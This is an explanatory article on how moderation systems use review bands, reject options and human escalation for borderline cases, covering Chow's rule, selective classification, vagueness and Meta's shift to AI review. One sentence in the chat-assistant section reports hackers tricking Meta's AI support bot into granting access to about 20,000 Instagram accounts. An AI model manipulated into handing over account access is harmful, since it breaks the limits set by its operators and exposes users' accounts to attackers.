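# Reject options, review bands and human escalation as ways of handling borderline cases

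## Why some automated decisions have a third outcome

Online platforms use software to decide whether a post may stay up, and AI companies use it to decide whether a chatbot should answer a request. The simplest systems have two outcomes, yes and no. Many systems add a third, in which the software passes the case to a human reviewer without a verdict, or applies a milder measure such as showing a post to fewer people. Since the 1950s, machine-learning researchers have worked on programs that can decline to classify an item. They call this abstention, or a reject option, though "reject" here does not mean refusing the content. Passing a case from software to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior one, is called escalation.

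### A comment and a question

In January 2021, two Facebook users argued under a post about the Russian protests in support of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader. One wrote that the Moscow protesters were school children, mentally "slow" and "shamelessly used". The other, a self-described elderly person who had joined the protest in Saint Petersburg, ended a long reply by calling the critic a "cowardly bot". The critic reported the comment, and Facebook removed it under a rule against "negative character claims" about private adults.

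The protester appealed, and the case reached the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. According to the Board's May 2021 decision, *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia*, Facebook counted "cowardly" as a negative character claim but not "bot". The public rules did not define "negative character claim", but Facebook's internal guidelines defined it as terms that attack a person's "mental or moral qualities" and excluded claims solely about a person's actions. The Board accepted that the removal fit the letter of the rule, but restored the comment because it found the rule unclear and the removal disproportionate in a heated political exchange.

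OpenAI's post *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A rule against helping people make weapons is aimed only at the last of these users, but all three might type the same sentence.

### From a score to three outcomes

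A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, here "breaks the rule" and "keeps the rule". Engineers build one by adjusting a model until its outputs match as closely as possible the labels that people have given to a large set of items. The model then gives each new item a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free tool that scores text and images, includes an example of a frame from a war film that scores about 0.86 for violence and about 0.38 for graphic violence.

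The 0.86 is the model's confidence that the image depicts death, violence or injury, and a film site may have no rule against such images. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. Scores also don't measure severity. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might well call the second more severe.

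A score leads to an action only once somebody has chosen a threshold. With a single threshold at 0.5, the system removes whatever scores above it and allows whatever scores below, so it treats a comment at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99. A second threshold allows a third outcome, human review, for scores between the two, a range called the review band. *How to select thresholds*, a guide by the moderation vendor Unitary, describes a system that blocks "definitely toxic" content above the high threshold and sends "maybe toxic" content above the lower one to review. The width of the band can be set by comparing the harm of a review with that of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) restates the standard formula, Chow's rule, which gives a band from 0.2 to 0.8 when a review counts as one fifth as bad as an error.

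Suppose a platform sets its thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, and 100 comments arrive.

| Score | Comments | Break the rule | Keep the rule | Action | Errors by the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 60 | 3 | 57 | Allow | 3 misses |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Send to review | None |
| Above 0.7 | 20 | 18 | 2 | Remove | 2 false alarms |

A miss is a comment that breaks the rule but stays up, and a false alarm is one that follows the rule but is taken down. The system decided 80 of the 100 comments, so its coverage is 80%. It got 5 of those 80 wrong, so its selective risk, the error rate among the comments it decided, is 5/80, or 6.25%. Researchers call this approach selective classification.

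Suppose that ten of the 20 middle comments score below 0.5 and four of those break the rule, while the other ten score above 0.5 and six of those break it. A single threshold at 0.5 would add four misses and four false alarms to the 5 errors outside the band, for 13 errors in 100 comments. Sending the 20 middle comments to reviewers lowers the error rate of the automated decisions from 13% to 6.25%, but whether the whole system improves depends on the reviewers. If they get every comment right, 5 errors remain. If they do no better than chance, they will add about 10 errors, for a total of around 15, which is worse than having no band.

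This arithmetic assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of items scored 0.7 break the rule. Raw scores often aren't. Unitary warns that a 0.5 from its models may mean 20% confidence in one category and 70% in another, so applying the same pair of thresholds to both would send reviewers mostly harmless items from the first and mostly violations from the second. In *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a Microsoft support moderator, navba-MSFT (2024), passed on a stronger caution that developers should not interpret OpenAI's scores as probabilities at all. A platform can largely correct the problem by labelling a sample, counting how many items at each score break the rule, and replacing the score with that frequency. However, OpenAI notes that policies that depend on its scores may need recalibration when it upgrades its model.

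However, a calibrated classifier can still be a poor one. In the table, 31 of the 100 comments break the rule, so a classifier that gave every comment a score of 0.31 would be perfectly calibrated on this batch. With these thresholds, it would send all 100 comments to the reviewers, even though the comments and the rule had not changed. The size of a review band is therefore poor evidence of how many cases the rule leaves undecided.

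### What philosophers mean by a borderline case

People who run moderation systems tend to call any case in the review band "borderline". Philosophers use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses "tall" as its standard example. A man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no measurement or analysis will settle whether he is. A word is vague if it has borderline cases of this kind.

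The same entry separates absolute borderline cases from relative ones. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a certain boy is obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index, and if that leaves her in doubt she can consult a weight-for-height chart. So long as some further method would give the answer, the boy is borderline only relative to the methods she has tried, and the trouble lies in her means of finding out. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle the matter, and then the question itself is incomplete. (Philosophers disagree about why inquiry fails, and some hold that a sharp line exists which nobody can know.)

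Vagueness can also produce numbers that look like a classifier's. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* plots a curve for "tall" that shows the probability that a given height exceeds the cut-off, which is assumed to vary around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm gets 0.5, and a man of 185 cm gets about 0.84.

A program that scores photographs for "tall" might return 0.5 for three men for different reasons. The first is 195 cm, but his photograph is badly blurred. The second is clearly 185 cm, but the person asking has not said whether they mean tall for a jockey or tall for a basketball player. Only the third is a borderline case in the philosophers' sense. He is 180 cm, his photograph is sharp, and the question is about ordinary adult men.

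### Three sources of doubt behind one score

Content rules create the same three kinds of doubt. Suppose a classifier gives each of three items a score of 0.5.

The blurred photograph corresponds to classifier uncertainty, where the doubt comes from the model's limited data or ability and a competent judge would have none. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People*, a 2026 decision, concerns two pieces of content that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had left both up, and the Board overturned that outcome. A reader who recognises the insult can easily apply a rule against hateful comparisons, but a model that has met these emojis mainly in harmless messages about animals might well return a score of 0.5. A better model would remove the doubt, and the Board in effect asked for one when it called for up-to-date training data suited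 to each region. It also asked for better human moderation, so a case that is clear to a competent judge may not be clear to every moderator.

The firework question is a case of request ambiguity, which is doubt about what the user means or intends. A better model helps much less here. If hobbyists and bomb-makers send the same words in equal numbers, 0.5 is the correct score for those words, and more training cannot change that because the words do not reveal the sender's intention. Context would help, such as the earlier conversation or the user's answer to a question about the purpose, but it can be hard to verify. Anthropic's published guidance for the chatbot Claude gives the example of a user who claims to be a doctor and asks about maximum medication doses. Such a claim can make a doubtful request more credible, but Claude typically cannot verify it, and people sometimes make such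 claims to obtain harmful help. An unverified answer may therefore shift the score without settling the case.

A policy can be vague about a case even when all the facts are known. The word "bot" in "cowardly bot" shows this better than "cowardly" does. If the protester had written only "bot", reviewers could still read the whole thread and would know that the target was a private adult who had made the report. The protester also told the Oversight Board that they took the critic for a paid bot with no first-hand experience of the protests. It would still be unclear whether "bot" attacks someone's moral qualities or describes what someone does for money, which the internal guidelines exclude. Facebook decided that "bot" was not a negative character claim. The Board had the same facts and wrote that "cowardly" and "bot" could be seen as one. A better model could at most predict which reading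 Facebook's reviewers tend to adopt.

A clearer rule removes this kind of doubt. Facebook could put "bot" on a list of covered terms, although it told the Board that it keeps no exhaustive list and that some regional teams maintain partial ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, stipulations in general change the question instead of answering it. A company that lists "bot" is choosing to treat the word as a character claim, and it could reasonably have made the opposite choice. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy still protects private adults who report "negative character or ability claims", and it now exempts business reviews as well as criminal allegations. The added exemption settles one group of cases but leaves the status of "bot" about as uncertain as before.

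"Cowardly" raises a different problem. The Board objected to the rule itself because it took no account of the political setting, but did not dispute that the word fell under it. It recommended that Facebook require moderators to assess that setting. The same objection would apply to a classifier that applied the rule perfectly, with a score close to 1.

Actual cases often mix the sources. A request's purpose can be unclear while the rule that covers it is also vague. Anthropic, for example, forbids Claude to give "serious uplift" to people seeking weapons capable of mass casualties, and "serious" has borderline cases, as "tall" does. A user's honest statement of purpose would not settle how much technical detail amounts to serious help. Some researchers, including Bachar, Levi and colleagues in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), try to measure the sources separately. The models in that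 paper may answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" as well as yes or no.

A score of 0.5 does not distinguish the three items, and a system with a review band sends them all to a reviewer. A reviewer who knows the emoji insult can decide in seconds. For the firework question, the reviewer sees the same sentence that the classifier scored and may have to ask the user for more information. For "bot", the reviewer has to decide what the rule will mean, and the next reviewer may decide differently. It therefore matters whether the cases in the middle are borderline under the rule itself or only hard for the classifier.

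There are four main views of the middle category. The first is that it holds the cases where the risk of an error is worse than the burden of a review, whatever the source of the doubt. The second is that it is a queue, as large as the number of available reviewers allows. The third is that it is the boundary of a vague concept, so the rule really does leave its cases unsettled. The fourth is that it is a stopgap that graded responses should replace. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) supports this last view by arguing that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal suits requests with both harmless and harmful uses especially badly.

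## How large platforms divide content between allow, review and block

A post on a large platform goes through several automated steps before a person looks at it, and most posts never reach a person. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual sequence. It draws on two years of discussions with six companies, including Meta, Google, Reddit and Bumble.

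### From upload to appeal

When a user uploads a video, the platform's software first compares it with databases of material the platform has already banned, and blocks any match without scoring it. One wrong entry can therefore cause many wrong removals. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to Meta's database. Of the 215 users who appealed the removals, 98% succeeded, but Meta kept the cartoon in the database until the case reached the Board.

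If there is no match, the video typically goes live within seconds, and classifiers score it shortly before or after that. In Meta's 2022 description of its system, one model predicts whether a post is graphic violence, for example. Separate software then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Meta can therefore change what happens to a video that scores 0.8 without altering the model that produced the score.

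If the score is high enough, the platform may remove the video automatically. How often this happens depends heavily on the type of violation. Ofcom cites Pinterest, where fully automated tools removed 99% of the posts taken down as spam in late 2022, but only 3% of those taken down for self-harm and harmful behaviour.

A video with a low score stays up without a moderator approving it, because moderators generally see only what a classifier has flagged or somebody has reported. A violation with a low score can therefore stay up indefinitely if nobody reports it.

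A video with a score in between goes into the review queue. It may stay up while it waits, sometimes for hours, though the platform may show it to fewer people. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that the company uses automation to find a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge. A moderator who finds the case difficult can escalate it to a more experienced colleague or a senior leader. The platform may also refer illegal material to the police.

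If the platform removes the video, the user can normally appeal and may be able to add context. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of those users explained what they had meant, and a third of those who did said the post was a joke. An appeal can lead to human review of a post that skipped the review band before it was removed, but it doesn't always. In a case about footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that a classifier score had determined both the removal and the rejection of the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage.

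Platforms describe their thresholds for removal and review mostly in words. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), written by two Facebook executives, says that Facebook's systems may remove a post when they are "near-certain" that it breaks a rule, and that less certain cases go to reviewers. Ofcom refers only to "a sufficiently high degree of confidence". Neither gives the score required for automatic removal or the score at which a post is sent to review.

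Outsiders can sometimes learn which way a threshold has moved. Early in the Israel-Gaza war in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence it required before removing content from the region under four of its policies. Its systems then automatically removed posts that would otherwise have waited for a reviewer or stayed up, including many that broke no rule. An earlier change had the opposite effect. After an Instagram classifier removed a breast cancer awareness post for nudity, Meta improved its recognition of context such as text in images. In 30 days in early 2023, this sent reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the system would previously have removed. Both changes altered how many posts fell in the review band without altering what the rules prohibited.

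### What orders the queue

Meta ranks posts in its review queue by how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule. Ofcom points out that if reviewers took posts in order of arrival, a harmful video attracting millions of viewers would have to wait behind every older report, however trivial.

Meta does not explain how it combines severity, virality and likelihood of violation, but a simple multiplication shows why they matter. Suppose a comment scores 0.9 as a mild insult and will get 200 views, while a video scores 0.4 as incitement to violence and will get 50,000. The expected number of views of violating content is 180 for the comment (0.9 × 200) and 20,000 for the video, so the video should be reviewed first even before accounting for the greater severity of incitement. Ofcom notes that the weights involve a choice between protecting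 many users from something mildly harmful and protecting fewer users from something much worse.

None of the three factors measures uncertainty. If two posts are equally severe and equally popular, and one scores 0.65 and the other 0.5, the reviewer gets the 0.65 first, although the other is more uncertain. An insult such as "cowardly bot", deep in a comment thread, would rank low on severity and probably on reach, however hard it is to classify. King and Gotimer expected reviewers to see fewer reports of minor possible violations with few viewers. The posts that reviewers see are therefore a poor sample of the cases that the rules leave open.

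Platforms need a separate route into the review queue for user reports, because a classifier cannot flag a violation it has failed to recognise. The person reporting may also know context that the model lacks, such as whom an insult was aimed at. Ofcom found that platforms generally design their processes to review every reported item, and that some prioritise reports from trusted organisations. Facebook then puts user reports and the posts flagged by its classifiers into a single ranking.

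Meta's reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on reports. Many of these concerned minor or clearly harmless posts, and the resulting decisions did little to improve the classifiers. When software can analyse the reported content, Meta now lets it settle the report without a human reviewer.

### Higher thresholds in 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, would focus on illegal and high-severity content. Meta would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed a post, and it planned to drop most of its demotions. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but make fewer mistaken removals.

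For minor violations, the change largely replaced the review band with user reports. A mild insult with a score of 0.6 might once have gone to a reviewer because of its score, but after the change it would stay up unless a user reported it.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the company was removing millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024. Meta estimated that one to two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. It then turned off some automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It reported that mistakes in the US had halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

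A company can cut the number of mistaken removals by removing less, and Meta did act on less content across a range of policy areas. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is therefore a better measure of accuracy. The December estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at around 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. These figures may not cover the same removals as the December estimate, but they suggest that accuracy improved less than the American numbers might imply.

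To calculate precision, Meta's staff label a sample of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* explains that two people may label the same item, with a third breaking the tie if they disagree. A tie-break makes sense if one of the two has made a mistake. But if the rule itself doesn't settle the case, as with "bot", the third person's vote still decides whether the removal counts as a success or an error.

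Higher thresholds should also let more violations through. Meta measures these by prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating content. Between the end of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more and kept rising over the following year and a half, apart from one interruption recorded in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

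| Quarter | Violent and graphic content as a share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect how samples are labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
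| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but the thresholds explain only part of the increase. The best evidence of their effect comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed another rise directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and said it had taken steps to limit the damage. Some of the later increase may be due to stricter labelling rather than more violence. The 2026 figures are even harder to compare because Meta announced in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

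### Language models in the review queue

When a platform raises its removal threshold, more posts either go to reviewers or stay up. By early 2025, Meta was also using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take items out of review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule.

In the earlier example of 100 comments, 20 went to reviewers and 10 of those broke the rule. If a language model correctly cleared six of the harmless ones, reviewers would spend less time on harmless comments, and 10 of the 14 left (about 71%) would be violations. But if the model cleared a violation by mistake, the comment would stay up and no reviewer would see it.

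*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta train such models. The researchers give the model the policy, the post and some account details, and ask it to reason step by step before it answers. They then compare the probability it assigns to a violation with a threshold, set on a separate batch of labelled examples to meet a target for errors or costs.

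The team found that these probabilities tend to bunch near 0 and 1. The model's written reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model gives its answer, so the answer looks almost certain. A review band from 0.3 to 0.7 would then catch few posts, even if the model were wrong about many. One remedy is to run the model several times on the same post and average the results. If seven runs out of ten give 0.99 and three give 0.01, the average is just under 0.70, which puts the post in the review band even though no single run would have.

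In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside review companies. Accenture had been one of these companies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta called this approach "AI-first enforcement" and promised to adopt it only where the technology had consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. In one early test, the new systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

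The announcement also described a different role for human reviewers. In 2020, King and Gotimer had reserved human review for cases where the software's predictions were less certain, giving the example of bullying, which depends heavily on context. In 2026 Meta still promised that people would handle the most "nuanced" decisions, but its specific examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Those decisions have serious consequences, but some may be quite easy to make. Comments that are hard to classify but have little at stake could lose human review under this arrangement.

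In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of sparing reviewers from horrific material. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

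In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's review requests. According to the summary of that report in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, the company aimed to automate 90% or more of the work for some categories of violation by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the 90% as a share of staff, but the target was for review work, and only in some categories.

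The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds, from the same report, that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, although the company disputed that cost was the reason. It also says that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers usually read a vague rule in a certain way, the models will probably learn to do the same. The models' consistency would then not be evidence that the rule itself determined their decisions.

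On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then, a day later, automated protections that had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. Under both explanations, the system reacted to patterns of activity, so a review band for doubtful content would not have caught the mistake. In Brazil, where President Lula's campaign had accused Meta of restricting its posts, the company told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, which means the restriction would take effect before the review.

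In November, Meta employees described the results to the Guardian. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also said the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users had a harder time getting mistakes corrected. One employee called reviewers "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions.

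Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. It rejected claims of political bias. The employees and the company could both be right. An average over all decisions includes many easy ones, so it can improve while decisions about satire in a less common language get worse. To answer the complaint, Meta would need to give separate figures for these groups.

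The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase could come from more takedowns, more people knowing where to report them, or both. The count also doesn't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes.

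TikTok has moved in a similar direction. It cut hundreds of jobs in Malaysia in 2024, many of them in moderation, and in August 2025 put several hundred British trust and safety jobs at risk. It planned to move some of the British work to other European offices, so AI was not the only replacement. The company said at the time that automation took down about 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. Clear violations are the easiest to automate, so that figure is weak evidence of who decides the doubtful cases.

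### Chat assistants

A chatbot developer can score each message much as a platform scores a post. OpenAI offers its moderation scores only as signals, so the developer has to decide what happens to messages with mid-range scores.

Sending the middle cases to a person rarely works for a chatbot, because the user expects an answer at once. Meta's support assistant typically responds in under five seconds, while a post may wait hours for a moderator. Ofcom noticed a similar difficulty with private messaging, where people expect messages to arrive quickly and only one or a few people will read them. Deleting a chatbot's answer later does not take back the information, because the answer reaches its whole audience immediately, whereas a platform can leave a doubtful video up for an hour and still remove it before most of its potential audience has seen it.

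The developer therefore needs a middle outcome that software can carry out alone. The chatbot might ask what the user intends, give only part of the answer, or refuse. A person can read the conversation afterwards and suspend the account, but by then the chatbot has already answered.

The same problem is more serious when an assistant can take actions. In 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, about 20,000 of them according to Hutchinson. A human reviewer might have stopped some of those requests, but only if the system had held them for review before acting.

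## The review band as a cost calculation: Chow's rule and selective classification

On one view, whether an item belongs in the middle category, the review band, depends only on whether the risk of error in an automatic decision outweighs the time and money a review would take. To decide whether to send the "bot" comment to a reviewer, Facebook's staff would need an estimate of how likely it is to break the rule and a figure for how serious each kind of mistake would be. They would not have to settle whether "bot" is a vague case first.

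### Chow's rule

The idea comes from work in the 1950s on machines that read cheques by scanning numerals printed in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, but because of smudged printing and electronic noise, the signal seldom matched any character exactly. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best way to handle these imperfect signals in a 1957 paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's design calculated how probable each character was, given the signal, and had an extra output for rejecting the character. A rejected character would be scanned again or inspected by a person.

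Chow assigned each outcome a cost, lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and highest for a misreading. Different misreadings could have different costs, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine then picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a correct reading costs 0, every misreading costs 1 and a rejection costs t. If the most probable character has probability m, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − m, the chance of being wrong, while rejecting it always costs t. The machine should therefore reject when m is below 1 − t. If correcting a misread cheque costs $10 and a clerk's inspection costs $1, t is 0.1, and the machine should accept only characters that are at least 90% probable.

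The rule also shows when rejection stops being worthwhile. With two classes, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5, so a machine that follows the rule rejects nothing once t exceeds 0.5. With ten digits, the limit is 0.9.

Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states the general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the model's prediction is at least the cost of abstaining. The loss can be any measure of how bad a wrong answer is, so some errors can count more than others.

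### Unequal costs

A content platform needs that general form because few people would consider leaving up a threat and taking down a joke equally serious errors.

Let p be the probability that a post is harmful. Allowing it costs nothing if it is harmless and the price of a miss if it isn't, so the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. A review costs a fixed sum, on the assumption that the reviewer is always right and always available. (Real reviewers are neither, which changes the arithmetic.)

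Suppose a miss costs $20, a false alarm $2 and a review $0.50.

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.20 | $1.98 | $0.50 | Allow |
| 0.05 | $1.00 | $1.90 | $0.50 | Review |
| 0.09 | $1.80 | $1.82 | $0.50 | Review |
| 0.50 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | Review |
| 0.80 | $16.00 | $0.40 | $0.50 | Block |

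Allowing and reviewing cost the same when 20p = 0.50, which gives p = 0.025. Blocking and reviewing cost the same when 2(1 − p) = 0.50, which gives p = 0.75. The review band therefore runs from 0.025 to 0.75.

This band differs greatly from the everyday idea of a doubtful case. A post with a 5% chance of being harmful is almost certainly fine, but it should go to review because a miss costs $20, so allowing such posts costs an average of $1 each. A post with an 80% chance of being harmful is much more doubtful, yet the platform should block it without review. Review is most valuable when the chance of harm is about 9%, where it saves roughly $1.30 over the better automatic decision. At 50%, which most people would call maximum uncertainty, it saves only 50 cents.

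The earlier example of 100 comments used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, which are right if both errors cost the same and a review costs three tenths as much as an error. At the new prices, the three misses cost $60, the two false alarms $4 and the 20 reviews $10, for a total of $74. If the platform also reviewed the 60 low-scoring comments, it would pay $30 more for reviews but avoid the $60 of misses, reducing the total to $44.

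As reviews get more expensive, the band narrows from both ends. At $1 a review it runs from 0.05 to 0.5, and at $1.50 from 0.075 to 0.25. In general, if M is the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of a review, the band runs from r/M to 1 − r/F. The two ends meet when r equals MF/(M + F), here about $1.82. Above that price the band disappears, and the platform uses a single threshold at F/(M + F), or about 0.09.

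The band can also vanish because a miss costs less than a review. If missing a mild insult costs only 40 cents, a 50-cent review is never worth buying, even when a miss is certain. The platform should then block mild insults that score above about 0.83 and leave the rest alone. Raising the cost of a false alarm widens the band instead. An increase from $2 to $10 moves the upper end from 0.75 to 0.95 and leaves the lower end where it was.

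Meta's changes of January 2025 fit this pattern fairly well. A company that gives more weight to mistaken removals should require more confidence before it removes anything, and one that gives less weight to missed insults should stop paying people to look for them. Waiting for a user's report also makes some sense, because a report suggests that the insult hurt somebody, which makes missing it worse. Meta has not published any such weights, though, and it could have made the changes for other reasons.

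### What each extra abstention buys

In a 1970 paper, Chow examined how many errors a system avoids for each item it declines to decide. At the edge of the review band, the chance of error is exactly t. If t is 0.2, widening the band by another 100 items avoids about 20 errors and sends about 80 correct decisions to review. As the band widens further, the items at its edge are less likely to be misclassified, so each further error takes more reviews to avoid. This relationship is Chow's error-reject tradeoff. On a graph of the error rate against the rejection rate, the slope at any point is −t.

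Every item that the system decides has a chance of error of at most t, so the error rate among decided items cannot exceed t. Every item that it rejects has a chance of error of at least t. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, used that second fact to show that the rejection rate, which is the band's share of all items, is at most the error rate without rejection divided by t. The 100 comments had 13 errors under a single threshold, so with t at 0.3 the band could hold at most 43 of them, and it held 20. A very large band is therefore a sign that the classifier is weak or that reviews cost little, so long as the scores are calibrated probabilities.

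Chow worked through a case in which measurements from two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width. With t at 0.2 and the centres of the curves two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give a rejection rate of about 33%, and errors fall from 16% of all items to 4.5%. With the centres four standard deviations apart, the rejection rate is 4%, and errors fall from 2.3% to 0.9%. The costs and class definitions are the same in both cases, so most of the band disappears because the measuring instrument is better.

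Another of Chow's examples shows that a small drop in the cost of a review can create a large band where there was none. Values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for items in class A and between 0.5 and 2.5 for items in class B, and the classes are equally common. An item between 0.5 and 1 is twice as likely to be an A as a B, so calling it an A carries a one-in-three chance of error. If a review costs more than a third as much as an error, the best system classifies every item and gets one in eight wrong. If a review costs slightly less than that, the best system rejects every item in the overlap, which is three eighths of all items, and makes no errors.

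Chow also saw a practical use for the tradeoff. Counting errors takes a lot of work because someone has to inspect each decision, while a machine can count its own rejections. If the probabilities are right, an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without inspecting any decisions. If the engineer does inspect a sample, a mismatch between the measured and calculated curves means that the probabilities are wrong.

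### Fixing the error rate when nobody can state the costs

The prices of $20 and $2 were invented, and real ones are hard to find. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver when its confidence is low. It is hard to put a number on how bad a needless handover is relative to a crash.

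Engineers can avoid the question by setting a limit on the error rate or the coverage (the share of items the system decides) instead. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two standard versions. The designer either sets a maximum error rate for the decided items and looks for the system that decides the most items, or sets a minimum coverage and looks for the system with the lowest error rate.

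Both versions use the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the error rate among accepted items) against coverage (the share of items accepted). To draw it, an engineer sorts labelled items from the most to the least confident prediction, then works down the list and records both values after each item. Chow's error rate is a share of all items, so 5 errors among 80 accepted comments out of 100 give an error rate of 5% on Chow's measure and a selective risk of 6.25%.

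A system at the far end of the curve never makes a mistake. Chow's 1957 paper described one, which rejects a signal whenever more than one character could have produced it. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the same goal for systems that learn from examples, calling it perfect selective classification. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), their system keeps every candidate rule that agrees with all the labels so far, and decides an item only if all those rules give it the same label.

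Suppose a system is learning a length limit for posts and has seen moderators allow a post of 200 characters and remove one of 300. Any limit between the two fits the evidence, so the system allows posts up to 200 characters, removes those of 300 or more, and abstains in between. If a moderator then allows a post of 250 characters, the band shrinks by half. No method that guarantees no errors can decide more items than this one. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes how El-Yaniv and Wiener bounded the size of the band using the smallest number of the labelled examples that would leave the same set of possible rules. In the length example, that number is two.

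The guarantee requires that one of the candidate rules is correct and that the labels always follow it. Cases then fall in the band only because the system has seen too few labels, and more labels would resolve them. Content moderation often doesn't meet this condition. If one reviewer removes "cowardly bot" and another leaves an identical comment up, no candidate rule agrees with both labels, so the method rules out every candidate.

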